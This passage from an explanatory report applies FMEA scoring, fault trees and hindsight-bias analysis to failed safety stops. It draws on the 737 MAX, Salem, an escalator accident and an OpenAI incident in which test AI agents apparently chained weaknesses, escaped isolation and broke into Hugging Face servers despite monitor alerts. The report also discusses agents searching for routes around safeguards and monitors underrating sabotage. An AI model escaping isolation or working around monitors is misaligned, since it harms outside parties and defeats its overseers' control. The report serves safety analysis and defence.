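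The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this assumption in 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted movement in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. On the flights that crashed, one faulty sensor activated MCAS and produced conflicting warnings about speed and altitude. The same fault therefore created the danger and made the pilots less likely to deal with it in time.

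In this case, the analysis listed the failure but rated its severity too low. US rules don't allow designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, so rating the failure "major" rather than "catastrophic" made it easier to justify relying on one sensor.

MCAS is known to have activated because of a faulty sensor on three passenger flights. One crew recovered with help from an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the other two aircraft crashed. Three flights are too few to establish how often crews fail, but they are enough to rule out a very low rate. If crews failed only once in 100 such emergencies, the chance of two or more failures in three would be about 1 in 3,400. The assumption that crews would rarely fail was therefore wrong, unless many other crews recovered and nobody recorded it.

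The designers of an escalator stop button also assume that somebody will respond. Perez, citing press reports, notes that in the Boston escalator accident of February 2026, two riders briefly pulled at the trapped man and then moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 in the morning. The two riders had tried to help but did not use the button, although an inspection would have found nothing wrong with it.

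Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. This figure is unsuitable for scoring the row because pulling at a trapped man counts as intervening but doesn't stop the steps. A team that relied on it would expect nobody to help about one time in ten, an occurrence score of 5. The row should read "nobody presses the button within a minute", and the team should score it by watching what people do in a drill.

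### What teams would probably have scored

The scores below are estimates of what a reasonable team might have written before each event. They use the invoice company's scales, except that death counts as a severity of 10.

| Case | Likely row | S | O | D | RPN | What the case revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | Staff see a warning and let the test continue | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 | The isolation had failed too, so severity was 10 |
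| Email agent | The agent acts without asking | 5 | 3 | 8 | 120 | The trial was too small to support the occurrence score |
| Salem | One breaker fails to open | 2 | 2 | 6 | 24 | Both breakers had the same fault |
| 737 MAX | The system pushes the nose down without cause | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 | Pilots could not be relied on to correct it |
| Escalator | Nobody presses the button | 10 | 3 | 3 | 90 | Willing helpers did not use the button |

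Only one of these rows reaches the common threshold of 100. The severity scores for OpenAI, Salem and the 737 MAX are low because another safeguard was assumed to work in each case. These safeguards were the isolation around the test for OpenAI, the other breaker for Salem and the pilots for the 737 MAX.

The invoice team faced the same choice when scoring the severity of the failed stop, and the 737 MAX is a strong argument for a 10 rather than a 7. If the team relies on a human response, that response needs its own row, with an occurrence score based on a realistic rehearsal.

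### Linking the rows

The team can't also consider every combination of failures, because there are too many. The 120 entries in the invoice grid form 7,140 pairs and 280,840 groups of three. At five minutes each, the pairs alone would take 595 hours.

A team can concentrate on pairs with a visible connection and link two rows if any of these is true:

- one cause could produce both failures, as with the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX
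- one row relies on the other as a safeguard, as OpenAI's staff relied on the isolation
- one failure makes people slower or less careful in the other, as false alarms do to the clerk

The six failure modes on the invoice company's short list form only 15 pairs, which the team could check in just over an hour. Each linked pair then gets its own row. For example, "the stop command fails and nobody can cancel the bank login" would have a severity of 10. Its occurrence rating would depend mainly on what the two failures share, such as a manager who holds both passwords.

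This approach would probably have caught the problem at Salem, because the two breakers' identical design and shared maintenance were an obvious link. It would have worked less well for the OpenAI agents, which used several weaknesses in sequence. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately", and that gaps can also come from several small changes that seem unrelated when people make them.

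### What a fault tree adds

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with one bad outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Two kinds of gate join the events. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen.

Suppose the outcome is "forged payments continue for a whole day after the first one". For the invoice company, this could happen in three ways:

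- nobody learns of the fraud (A)
- somebody learns of it, but nobody orders a stop (B)
- somebody orders a stop, but the stop command fails (C) and so does the switch at the bank (D)

The tree is then:

outcome = A OR B OR (C AND D)

Engineers call A, B and the pair C and D the minimal cut sets, meaning the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the outcome. With invented probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.004 for C and 0.01 for D, and assuming independence, the probability of the outcome is:

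1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.004 × 0.01) = 0.28

A perfect stop command would leave this figure at 0.28, because the two technical failures together contribute only 0.00004. Halving the chance that nobody orders a stop would reduce it to 0.19. This result depends on the invented numbers, but OpenAI's test and the escalator are real cases in which people had a way to stop the system and didn't use it in time.

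A tree can also show a cause that two failures share. If the command and the switch both need the manager's password, "the manager is unreachable" becomes a cut set by itself. If that event has a probability of 0.05, the chance of the outcome rises to 0.32, and the two routes are more than 1,000 times as likely to fail together as they seemed.

Fault trees solve only part of the problem. Each tree covers one outcome and includes only the events that the analysts thought of. An ordinary tree also ignores the order of events, which mattered a great deal when OpenAI resumed its tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. STPA is a better choice when no part has failed.

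Multiplying probabilities is also unsafe when an agent is looking for a way around the safeguards. After finding one weakness, the agent can keep searching for the next, so the failures no longer coincide only by chance. For deliberate interference, the team should use the tree to find the possible routes and block the shortest first.

### OpenAI's plan for stops without a person

In response to the missed warnings, OpenAI plans to rely less on people to decide when to shut a system down. The company wrote in a letter to Congress, which Casar dates to 31 August, that its engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five days earlier, used stronger wording, describing the "end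 goal" as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Neither statement means that such a system is already running.

People still make the decision for now, but the rule has changed. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

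Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false, so it stops when people are unsure. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule helps only if the monitor rates the alert as severe, and OpenAI's monitor has sometimes given sabotage too low a priority in tests.

The response time looks reasonable for an attack like the one in July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the activity, so the whole process should take about an hour. In July the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face server to high-level control over several groups of servers. A response within an hour would have left time to prevent most of that, but a faster attack could leave much less.

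A fully autonomous stop would remove the late or missing human decision from the worksheet and make other rows more important. The monitor would both detect problems and trigger the stop, so if it missed a warning, the stop would not happen. False alarms would stop useful work without anyone checking them first. That is probably acceptable for an internal test, which OpenAI can run again, but less so for an agent partway through paying suppliers. The invoice company could let its monitor pause new payments automatically and leave a full shutdown to the manager.

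### What hindsight does to a score

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war and telling different groups that it had ended in different ways. He then asked them to judge how likely each ending would have seemed beforehand. Those who had been told an ending gave it a higher probability than those who had been told none.

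The same effect can influence judgements of OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Reuters reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing. Casar writes that OpenAI allowed its tests to continue after both alerts. This claim is slightly too harsh about the 5 July alert, because OpenAI took the software store offline and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later.

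It is fairer to judge the staff by what they knew on 27 June. They knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but not that the agents would attack another company. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell how alarming this one should have looked.

Even so, stopping would probably have been the better choice. If pausing a test costs $20,000 and a break-in at another company costs $20 million, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 1,000. These amounts are invented, but the conclusion would change only if a pause were very expensive or a break-in very unlikely. This argument doesn't depend on knowing what happened in July.

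Hindsight can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI reports that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But during the investigation, the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident. If the present system includes those improvements, it was tested on the same incident that its developers used to improve it. The result is still useful, but it is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack.

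A single failure should affect some FMEA scores more than others, but a team that has just read about a disaster may raise them all. One event can be enough to correct the severity score, because it proves that the harm is possible, but it should usually change the occurrence score much less. Suppose the invoice team estimates that its stop fails once in 100 demands, and gives this estimate as much weight as 100 rehearsals with one failure. One more failure raises the estimate to 2 in 101, or about 2 per cent, and the occurrence score stays at 3 or rises to 4. If the original estimate was only a guess, the team should change it more.

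The choice of cases adds to the distortion. People investigate disasters but seldom investigate warnings that came to nothing, so in a collection of investigations every ignored warning seems to lead to disaster. The opposite error occurred at Salem, where nobody looked closely at the failure of 22 February while the reactor seemed to have shut down normally.

The invoice team can limit both errors by dating its worksheets and never overwriting old scores. After an incident, somebody who doesn't know the outcome could score the decision using only the facts available when it was made. The team should also review some near misses and harmless alerts in the same way, including stops that succeeded only because a person happened to act.
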